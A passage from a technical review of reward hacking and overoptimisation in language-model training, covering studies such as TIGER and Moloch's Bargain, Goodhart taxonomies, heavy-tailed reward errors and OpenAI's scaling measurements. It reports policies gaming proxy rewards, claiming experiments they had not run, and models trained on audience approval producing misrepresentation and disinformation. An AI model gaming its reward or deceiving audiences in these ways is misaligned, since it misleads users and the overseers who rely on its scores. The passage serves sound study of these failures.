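A citation count combines the choices of a whole community, so it is weak evidence of what a particular researcher wants to work on. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a separate reward model for each of five judges. Two were researchers who had PhDs or were working towards them, and three were language models acting as researchers. All five rated the same 2,000 ideas, which language models had written in response to 400 real research requests.

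The two researchers' tastes were closer to each other's than to the language models'. A reward model trained on the second researcher's own ratings put 80% of new pairs of ideas in the order that researcher preferred. The figure was 75% for a reward model trained on the first researcher's ratings, and 46%, slightly worse than guessing, for one trained on ratings by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Haiku reward model also received a literature review with each idea. SciThinker's graders were different models and answered a different question. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about using language models to grade ideas for a researcher.

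Gu and colleagues then trained a small policy against each reward model. They expected the policies to score well without producing better ideas, for example by polishing the description, repackaging existing literature or claiming to have completed experiments. Their penalties also cover inventing gaps in earlier research, proposing impractical or trivial studies, choosing methods that don't fit the question, and writing more.

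To reduce the benefit of polish, a second language model rewrites each idea in neutral language before the reward model scores it. An LLM judge also grades the original for faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. The final reward is

taste score − five quality penalties − format penalty − length penalty.

Each quality penalty ranges from 0 to 1. The length penalty rises steadily from 0 at 2,000 characters to 2 at 4,000. An idea with a taste score of 4.6, quality penalties totalling 1 and a length of 3,000 characters therefore gets a reward of 2.6. Gu and colleagues used no KL penalty, so these deductions are the main restraint on the policy.

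They tested each part by leaving it out when training a policy for GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the three language models. Terra then chose between ideas from the full and reduced versions for 76 requests. The full version won 69 times against the policy trained without the quality judge, 51 times against the one without the taste score and 45 times against the one without neutral rewriting. The quality judge therefore mattered more than the taste score. By itself, the taste score was a poor target even for Terra, whose ratings it was based on.

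There is much less evidence from people. The first researcher preferred the matching policy's ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 cases, and the second in 17. Random choices would produce 19 or more about 10% of the time, and 17 or more about 29%. GPT-4.1 was also an old model by late 2026. As with SciThinker, nobody has carried out the ideas to see which were worth pursuing.

### Competing for customers, voters and readers

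Companies and political campaigns also have an incentive to train models on their audiences' reactions. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this with models that wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The title refers to a Scott Alexander essay in which the god Moloch stands for competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value.

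El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different biographies, who explained their reactions and chose a message. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the messages that won a majority. The second method, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The models were instructed to remain truthful, but the simulated audience saw only the messages, so a customer could not check a pitch against the product description.

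After training with text feedback, Llama won 55.9% of sales contests against its original version, 54.9% of election contests and 52.4% of social media contests. Qwen won 50.5%, 53.0% and 57.5%, respectively. El and Zou used GPT-4o to look for harmful content in messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles per setting. The table gives the percentage of messages GPT-4o flagged.

| Behaviour | Qwen before | After | Llama before | After |
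|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Unsafe encouragement in social media posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Nine of the ten rates rose. One trained model advertised a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone" although the product description did not mention silicone. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Counting populism as a harm is more debatable, and El and Zou accept that it can express genuine public feeling.

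The paper's abstract gives relative increases, which make the changes sound larger. Its most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is an increase from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. This figure is for Qwen only, and Llama's rate fell. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

Deception also can't explain most of the models' success. Llama's rate of misrepresentation in sales rose by about 0.3 percentage points, while its win rate was 5.9 points above an even split. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, this would explain only a small part of the gain. These numbers fit El and Zou's description of the harmful behaviour as a by-product.

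El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and other demographic details instead of biographies. The models again became more successful. Across both models and both training methods, populism rose an average of 19% and misrepresentation in sales rose 18%, in relative terms. But disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The side effects therefore depend on the audience, and the evidence is strongest for exaggerated marketing and populist language.

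The persuasive skill transferred to people. In 56.2% of 925 comparisons, human participants said they would be more likely to buy the product after reading the trained Llama model's description, which is close to the model's win rate in the simulation. El and Zou did not train models on real people's choices. They suggest that real users might penalise false claims because they can draw on outside knowledge. Developers could also compare each message with its source during training, as Corbitt did with headlines. This should catch an invented material or death toll, but it would be less effective against populist rhetoric, which need not contain a false statement.

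## Why selecting hard on an imperfect proxy fails

The policy that gave every Hacker News post the same headline and the policies that drifted towards stock phrases both earned higher scores, but their proxies failed for different reasons. The reward model for headlines was probably trained on few titles that didn't match their posts, while the endogenous reward directly measures how predictable text is. The cause of a failure affects how far a proxy can be optimised before it fails, and whether the true objective then stops improving or gets worse.

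Most of the theory represents the true objective by a number V and the proxy by a number U, and describes how V changes as someone selects for higher and higher U. This assumes that there is a single true objective, which some researchers dispute.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Scott Garrabrant proposed four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law in a 2017 blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) then gave simple models of each in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

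Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If an LLM judge's marks vary a little from one run to the next, the top-ranked essay out of 100 probably deserved a good mark and was also lucky, because selecting for high marks selects for both quality and luck.

In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches values where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Suppose a reward model learned from answers of up to 300 words, among which the longer ones were better. Those answers give little evidence about whether a 5,000-word answer is good. In Garrabrant's example, height helps in basketball, but the tallest person on record, at 2.72 metres, would have struggled to play because he needed leg braces to walk.

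Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. According to Garrabrant, this problem disappears when someone only chooses among existing cases. An editor who picks published abstracts that announce a dataset will mostly get real datasets, whereas a policy that writes the abstracts itself can announce a dataset that doesn't exist.

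Adversarial Goodhart involves other people or systems with their own goals. If job applicants learn that an LLM judge screens cover letters for enthusiasm, even those who aren't enthusiastic will write as if they were. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where the incentive creates the problem. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras.

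These forms often occur together. For example, an answer padded to 5,000 words involves both causal and extremal Goodhart. Garrabrant considers the regressional form by far the most benign but also the hardest to avoid, because it appears whenever the proxy and the goal differ at all.

### Noise and the optimiser's curse

Suppose a judge gives an output the score U = V + E, where V is the output's true quality and E is the judge's error. V and E are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). If an output scores 4, its expected true quality is 2, because V and E have the same distribution and so contribute equally to the score on average. In general, the expected value of V given U is U/2.

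When the two spreads differ, Gao and colleagues give the formula

expected V = U × variance of V / (variance of V + variance of E),

for quantities that average zero. If the error has four times the variance of the true quality, only a fifth of a high score is real.

The table applies the U/2 rule to best-of-n. The last column shows what a judge with no error would achieve.

| Outputs drawn | Expected proxy score U | Expected true quality V | Expected V with a perfect judge |
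|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The gap between U and V grows from 1.09 at ten draws to 2.72 at 10,000, so the score becomes an increasingly misleading forecast. But V never falls, and the noise only makes the judge less efficient. It needs about 3,000 draws to find an output as good as a perfect judge would find in 100. Gao and colleagues point out that if this kind of noise were the only problem, the gold reward would always rise with the proxy.

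Decision analysts call the gap the optimiser's curse, after *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). Smith and Winkler showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased, because choosing this way favours overestimates. In their simplest example, quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. With 30 options it would be about 2.04. The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in true value, a pattern that still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected errors in their original simulation.

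Their remedy is to use Bayesian statistics to shrink each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. In the table, this means halving every score. Halving doesn't change which output comes first, so it improves the forecast but not the choice. Shrinking can improve the choice when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose a familiar kind of essay scores 3 with an error variance of 1, and an unusual one scores 3.5 with an error variance of 4. If true quality has a variance of 1, the adjusted scores are 1.5 and 0.7, so the familiar essay ranks first. To make this adjustment, a developer has to know how noisy the judge is on each kind of text.

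### Heavy-tailed errors

The reassuring result for noise depends on the shape of the bell curve, which makes extreme errors extraordinarily rare. A heavy-tailed distribution produces them more often. Formally, X is heavy-tailed if

e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0,

so its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay. Financial returns are a familiar example.

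Suppose an output scores U = 10. It could be very good and somewhat overrated (V = 5 and E = 5), or average and hugely overrated (V = 0 and E = 10). If V and E both follow bell curves, the first case is about 72 billion times as probable as the second. But if the probability of an error of size x falls in proportion to 1/x⁴, an error of 10 is only 16 times less probable than an error of 5, while a V of 5 remains extremely rare. The second case is then about 17,000 times as probable as the first.

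As a result, expected V rises and then falls as U increases. If E follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has this kind of tail, expected V peaks at about 1 when U is between 3 and 4, then drops to 0.4 at U = 10 and 0.2 at U = 20. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for errors that are independent of V and have a sufficiently heavier tail. As the selection threshold rises, the average V of the selected outputs eventually returns to what it was without selection, because the selection is then only finding errors.

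In this example V returns to its starting level but does not fall below it. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal.

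Heavy tails also undermine the KL penalty, which developers use to keep a policy close to its starting model. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can get an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence if it behaves normally nearly all the time and very rarely produces an output with an enormous score. Suppose scores follow the same t-distribution. The starting model exceeds 1,000 about once in a billion outputs. A policy that does so 1% of the time raises its average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. A policy that exceeds 100,000 once in 10,000 outputs also gains about 15, with a divergence of just 0.002 nats. If scores followed a standard normal distribution, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 112.5 nats.

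The penalty works as developers hope when the error is light-tailed and independent of V. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in this case, loosening the penalty raises V without limit, provided that V has no upper limit.

To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve. They also used a search algorithm to find token sequences that Starling scored highly. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would have taken about 13 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02, whereas heavy tails would have allowed a large increase for few nats. They could not search every sequence, so rarer exploits might still exist.

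An LLM judge that gives marks from 1 to 10 cannot produce arbitrarily large errors. Raw counts of citations or upvotes are more concerning, because a few items can receive thousands of times as many as a typical one. Developers can cap such a score, but the cap distorts it if the extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system with capped rewards, which would receive the same reward for a huge loss as for an even larger one.

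### Errors that depend on quality

If open reward models have light-tailed errors, heavy tails probably do not explain why optimising against them eventually lowers the gold reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that the errors depend on an answer's true quality. For example, whatever makes a reward model overrate an answer may also make the answer worse.

Selection can fail when the judge's error depends on quality, even if the judge is unbiased at every level of quality. In a counterexample from *Catastrophic Goodhart*, V follows a standard normal distribution. The judge is perfectly accurate on outputs with V above 1 or below −1, but its error on those in between has a standard deviation of 2. This resembles a judge that recognises brilliant and terrible essays but guesses about ordinary ones. About one output in a billion scores above 6 because it is that good, while about one in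 800 is ordinary and scores above 6 by luck. Nearly every output that scores above 6 is therefore ordinary. The expected V of the selected outputs stays below 1 however high the threshold, whereas with independent errors it would keep rising.

A developer would have to measure the true quality of the highest-scoring outputs to discover this problem. Averages would not reveal it, because the judge's errors cancel out at every level of quality and its scores correlate with V.

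### What the score leaves out

A proxy can cause harm through what it omits, even if it measures everything it covers perfectly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value and a limit on how much of them the world can contain at once. An optimiser improves a score that depends on only some of these attributes.

Their main example is a system that recommends content online. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of all four, but the score counts only revenue and engagement quality. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The table uses an invented starting point and follows one possible path.

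| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best overall | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy score | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the optimiser greatly increases revenue and engagement while slightly reducing diversity and well-being, and everyone is better off. Past the midpoint, each further gain is worth less than the diversity and well-being lost, and true value ends up lower than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same eventual loss whichever two attributes they put in the score.

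They prove that if the optimisation converges, it drives every omitted attribute to its minimum, because the optimiser can trade away any amount that remains for a higher score. The harm depends on how low the attributes can go. With a minimum of zero, true value cannot fall below 14.1 in this example. But the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and gains elsewhere cannot keep making up for it.

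The limit in scored text is often length. Suppose answers to the painkiller question are limited to 150 words, and the rubric gives points for the maximum dose but none for a warning about liver disease. A policy trained on this rubric will tend to replace the warning with more detail about the dose, even if the judge never makes a mistake. If answers could be longer, the policy would be less likely to drop the warning. Leaving an attribute out of the rubric does harm only when that attribute competes with something that earns points.

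Adding terms to the score can also backfire. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a simple environment where a system passes through a useful intermediate state on its way to the real goal. If the proxy gives even a small reward for the intermediate state, the highest-scoring policy may be to stay there forever. A tutor program rewarded for asking clarifying questions might likewise keep asking them and never give the explanation.

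### Leaving the region where the proxy was fitted

Researchers fit a reward model to the outputs they have, and optimisation then searches for outputs that score higher than any of those. Suppose the true quality of an answer is L − 0.1L², where L is its length in hundreds of words. Quality peaks at 500 words and then declines as readers lose patience. The researchers have only answers of 100, 200 and 300 words, with qualities of 0.9, 1.6 and 2.1. The best-fitting straight line is 0.33 + 0.6L, which is within 0.07 of the true quality for all three answers.

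A policy that maximises this line writes as much as possible. At 500 words the line predicts 3.3 and the true quality is 2.5, so the proxy has helped. At 1,000 words it predicts 6.3 and the true quality is 0. Testing the line on more answers of 100 to 300 words would only confirm that it is accurate in that range. Manheim and Garrabrant call this failure model insufficiency, because a more flexible curve and a wider range of data could have captured the relationship. They distinguish it from a change of regime, where the relationship itself changes at extreme values.

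Limits on what is possible can have the same effect. Garrabrant's example starts with U and V following correlated bell curves, then removes every point beyond a certain distance from the centre. With a correlation of 0.7 and a maximum distance of 5, the expected V rises to about 2.4 near U = 3.8 as more draws push U higher. After that, high values of both no longer fit inside the boundary. The expected V falls to about 0.8 at U = 4.9, and the single point with U = 5 has V = 0. The correlation among ordinary outputs is unchanged, but it no longer determines which output is selected.

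*Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Bayesian shrinkage handles the regressional form fairly easily, because the relationship between score and quality stays the same. The extremal form is harder to anticipate, because that relationship can change sharply without any sign in the earlier data.

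### Hackable proxies

Each of these failures involves a particular kind of error. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any imperfect proxy is safe whatever the optimiser does. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

true reward of π > true reward of π′, but proxy reward of π < proxy reward of π′.

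In other words, the proxy is hackable if moving to a policy it rates higher could ever make things worse.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy points than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable as long as the robot definitely cleans or definitely skips each room, because a choice of rooms that earns more proxy points than another is never worth less to the owner.

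This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. It is worth 1.5 points to the owner but scores only 0.5 on the proxy. Another policy cleans only the attic, which is worth 1 point to the owner and scores 1 on the proxy, so optimising the proxy now selects the worse policy.

The main theorem generalises this example. If a policy's probabilities can vary freely, even within a narrow range, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, and two weighted sums can agree about the direction of every small change only if they are essentially the same sum on a different scale. The theorem still applies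 when only policies close to the best possible proxy score are considered. With a finite list of policies, however, some imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists.

Training adjusts a language model's token probabilities continuously, so in practice every learned reward for text is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition. However, they say that the definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. In the example of independent noise, the judge puts a quarter of random pairs of outputs in the wrong order, yet best-of-n raises true quality no matter how many outputs it draws. The definition also counts behaviours that would be excellent but earn a low proxy score, even though an optimiser is unlikely to find them, just as, in their example, a robot learning to wash dishes will not solve climate change by chance.

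*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less strict definition. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, meaning the policy before optimisation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the rest of the definition as

true reward of the policy that maximises the proxy < true reward of the base policy.

The noisy judge passes this test because optimising its scores improves on the starting model. The content recommender's final state fails it because its true value is 14.1, down from 16 at the start.

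### The geometry of Goodhart's law

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the true reward often rises before it falls as a policy is optimised for a proxy. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to the direction in which that reward rises fastest. The angle between two of these directions measures how much the rewards disagree, and at 0° they rank every policy the same way.

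A walker wants to get as far north as possible across a field, but follows a compass that points north-east, so the proxy and the true objective differ by 45°. This works well at first, since each metre walked takes the walker 0.71 metres north. Then the walker reaches a straight fence that runs 20° south of east. Each metre walked along the fence still gains 0.42 metres towards the north-east, but it also takes the walker 0.34 metres south.

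The fence stands for a face of the shape, where some probability has reached zero and cannot go lower. In the interior, following the proxy always raises the true reward if the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is less than 90°. At a face, the policy can follow only the part of the proxy's direction that runs along the face, and this may point away from the true objective. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the risk grows as optimisation continues.

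The walker's slower progress is a warning, and the early-stopping rule relies on it. If the proxy and the true reward differ by at most an angle θ, optimisation should stop as soon as

proxy reward gained / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's direction vector.

In the example, the vector has length 1 and sin 45° is 0.71, so the walker stops when progress falls below 0.71. Progress is 1 in the open field, so the walker continues. It drops to 0.42 along the fence, so the walker stops there. If the fence had run 10° north of east, progress would have been 0.82, and the walker would have been right to continue because the path still led slightly north.

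In the preprint *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski and colleagues tested their account in small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 experiments. That percentage depends on how they generated the rewards, so it does not indicate how often the same thing happens to language models. The preprint reports that early stopping prevented the fall every time but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because the rule stops when any true reward within the angle θ might start to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising.

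The rule is also hard to apply to a language model. A developer would have to estimate how often the policy takes each action in an enormous number of situations, and would need a reliable upper limit on the angle θ. If θ is larger than that limit, the guarantee no longer holds, and the policy may do as badly as one trained with no stopping rule.

### When optimising a proxy is safe

Optimising a proxy without limit is safe, whichever optimiser is used, only if the proxy ranks all policies in the same order as the true objective. A score learned from human text will never do this, so in practice safety depends on what the score gets wrong, what it leaves out and how much it is optimised.

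Noise is tolerable if it is light-tailed and independent of true quality. A developer can partly check the tails by looking at the scores, as Kwa and colleagues did. Checking independence requires trusted judgements of the highest-scoring outputs, because a judge's average accuracy is weak evidence of its accuracy on the few outputs that selection will return.

A score must also cover every valued attribute that competes with the ones it rewards, unless something else, such as a hard minimum, stops the missing attributes from falling too far. For example, a rule could require every medical answer to include its safety warnings. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, in theory, optimisation can keep producing value if a person regularly revises which attributes the score includes.

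Choosing among existing outputs is safer than letting a policy write new ones to score well, because a feature such as announcing a dataset is then more likely to mean what it usually means. Garrabrant suggests that keeping a metric secret may help against people who would game it, but he does not expect this to work against a superintelligent adversary.

Finally, the amount of optimisation should match the evidence behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit for a simplified model in which the true qualities of possible responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The proxy comes from M comparisons, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With a KL divergence of at most K, the average true quality can rise by no more than

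σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)).

Divergence beyond K = ln(1 + 2pM) cannot raise this limit, because the comparisons contain no more information about which responses are good. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 1%, this threshold is 7.6 nats. A million comparisons would raise it only to 9.9 nats, and the largest possible gain from 3.9σ to 4.45σ. In this model, a comparison gives no information about responses outside the pair. A real reward model can generalise to similar responses, so it may support more optimisation than these figures suggest, but only where it generalises correctly.

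## Measured overoptimisation of learned reward models

Theory can show that a proxy will eventually fail, but a developer also needs to know when. OpenAI's researchers encountered overoptimisation around 2019, when they first trained GPT-2 on human comparisons, and OpenAI published the first extensive measurements three years later. Other researchers have since found that output quality also rises and then falls under other training methods, and that optimising against a more accurate reward model can produce worse results.

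### Two early cases at OpenAI

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive, happy tone. People saw four continuations of each passage and picked the best. A reward model learned from about 5,000 of these choices, and reinforcement learning then raised the policy's score from this model. A KL penalty kept the policy close to ordinary English. In a related test without the penalty, the policy produced text such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

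At one point a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the policy towards the text people would rate worst. This alone would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The combined effect was to maximise

−r − β × KL divergence,

where r is the reward model's score. The text therefore stayed fluent while its content became as bad as possible. The labellers' instructions said to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They later suggested letting any labeller halt a run, as workers on a Toyota production line can.

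The paper describes this case in a single paragraph, as does OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), and neither includes samples or training curves. The case is a programming error rather than overoptimisation, because the policy was trained to maximise a score that nobody had meant to set. But it shows that a KL penalty can keep text readable without making it better.

The story of the wedding parties is less certain. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 blog post, retells it as an anecdote from Paul Christiano and introduces it with the words "something like this". While Christiano was at OpenAI, researchers accidentally overoptimised a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever story they gave it to continue, the model ended up describing a wedding party. The plot usually led there plausibly, but at least once the model inserted a section break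 and began an unrelated story about a wedding. The reward model was probably more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding would have earned the highest score however the story began.

The post includes no samples or measurements of this model. The team tested only prompts from a fiction dataset, and Christiano knew of no further investigation. The post originally misstated how OpenAI had trained a different model, but the correction did not change the wedding story.

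A similar case is better documented, because OpenAI published samples from it. *Mysteries of mode collapse* describes these samples, which are summaries of Reddit posts written by a policy that researchers had overoptimised against a reward model trained on human feedback. The summaries consistently followed one template, including misspellings such as "postponees" and "thoghtwise".

### Measuring the decline with a gold reward

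Researchers have to measure quality many times during optimisation to find out when it starts to fall, and human ratings are too expensive for this. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a gold reward from a 6-billion-parameter reward model. The model came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions.

A policy generated pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model labelled the better answer in 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. They set the starting policy's average score to zero and scaled the gold reward so that one unit was one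 standard deviation.

The gold model makes mistakes too. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows the answers that best-of-n selected using a small proxy.

| Answers drawn | Answer selected | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
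| 30,000 | A pothole that lets water in | 0.95 | 0.55 |

After ten draws, the proxy's highest-scoring answer was no longer the correct one, but the gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge. Scores for a single question are noisy, and the pattern is clear only in averages over many questions. Even these averages measure only how far a proxy departs from the source of its labels, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may also depart from what people want.

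That second gap can be large. Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles, and the policy learned to copy about 98% of its summary sentences straight from the article. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 84% of the articles. The researchers disagreed, and suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. A gold reward trained on the same labels would probably have rated the copying highly as well.

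### How far best-of-n moves a policy

Gao and colleagues measure optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. They take the square root because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change. If a model answers "yes" 50% of the time, moving it to 60% produces a divergence of 0.02 nats, while moving it twice as far, to 70%, produces 0.08.

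The best-of-n formula for KL divergence follows from how selection changes each output's probability. Let u be the fraction of the starting policy's outputs that score lower than a given output. If there are no ties, best-of-n multiplies that output's probability by n × u^(n−1). With n = 2, the best output becomes twice as likely, a median output stays equally likely and the worst one disappears. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the selected outputs:

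KL = ln n + (n − 1) × average of ln u.

Among selected outputs, the average of ln u is −1/n, which gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

Going from 1,000 draws to 60,000 costs 60 times as much computation but increases d by only 0.73.

### Where the gold reward peaks

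As optimisation increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted a different curve to the gold reward for each of the two methods. In both curves, α and β are constants estimated from the data, and this β is unrelated to the weight of a KL penalty. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
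|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
| Distance at the peak | α / (2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α² / (4β) | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which all the gain is lost | α / β | e^(α/β) |

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold reward peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 draws, and the policy has then improved by 1.25 standard deviations. Losing all of that gain would require d = 5, or about 200 billion draws. A developer using best-of-n can therefore go past the peak but could hardly take enough draws to return to the starting reward.

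Reinforcement learning can go much further. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, its gain peaks at d = 4.5, or 20 nats, and falls to zero at d = 12.2, or about 148 nats. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the formula kept holding, a run e (about 2.7) times as long as it took to reach the peak would end no better than it began.

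Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then accurately predicted the gold reward for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. Neither formula describes the proxy score well. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart, as the policy's answers move outside the range of the proxy's training data.

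Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look more alike when compared at the same proxy score instead of the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score for the same gold reward, but its gold reward eventually peaked higher than that of best-of-n.

### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Larger reward models were harder to overoptimise. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with reward model size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep α the same for every size, while β fell as the reward model grew. A small fall in β moves the peak a long way, because β appears in the exponent of the formula for the peak's location. With α = 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the gold reward there from 1.36 to 1.79.

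More data also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons, below which reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Going through the same 2,000 comparisons four times barely helped, whereas 8,000 different comparisons clearly did. Above the threshold, larger reward models generally improved faster with more data. Gao and colleagues found that the threshold was about the same for all sizes, but note that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this.

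The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers had expected. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than the one with 1.2 billion, so it gained less from optimisation. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The comparison covers only two sizes, both small by current standards. The researchers also warn that their curves may not hold for a policy capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model.

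### The same pattern without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they train the policy directly on the comparisons, so that it serves as its own implicit reward model. The policy is then not trained to score highly against a fixed reward model, but this does not necessarily rule out overoptimisation.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, still found the same rise and fall. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each method, they tried seven settings that let the policy move different distances from its starting point. In place of a gold reward, they used GPT-4's comparisons of the policies' summaries with human-written ones.

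As the policies moved further from their starting model, their win rates rose and then fell. When the settings allowed a large KL divergence, most runs did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data. These runs began to get worse before they had seen any comparison twice, so repetition cannot explain the decline.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, like the one for best-of-n, fitted about as well as their formula. The results support a peak followed by a decline more than they support a particular formula.

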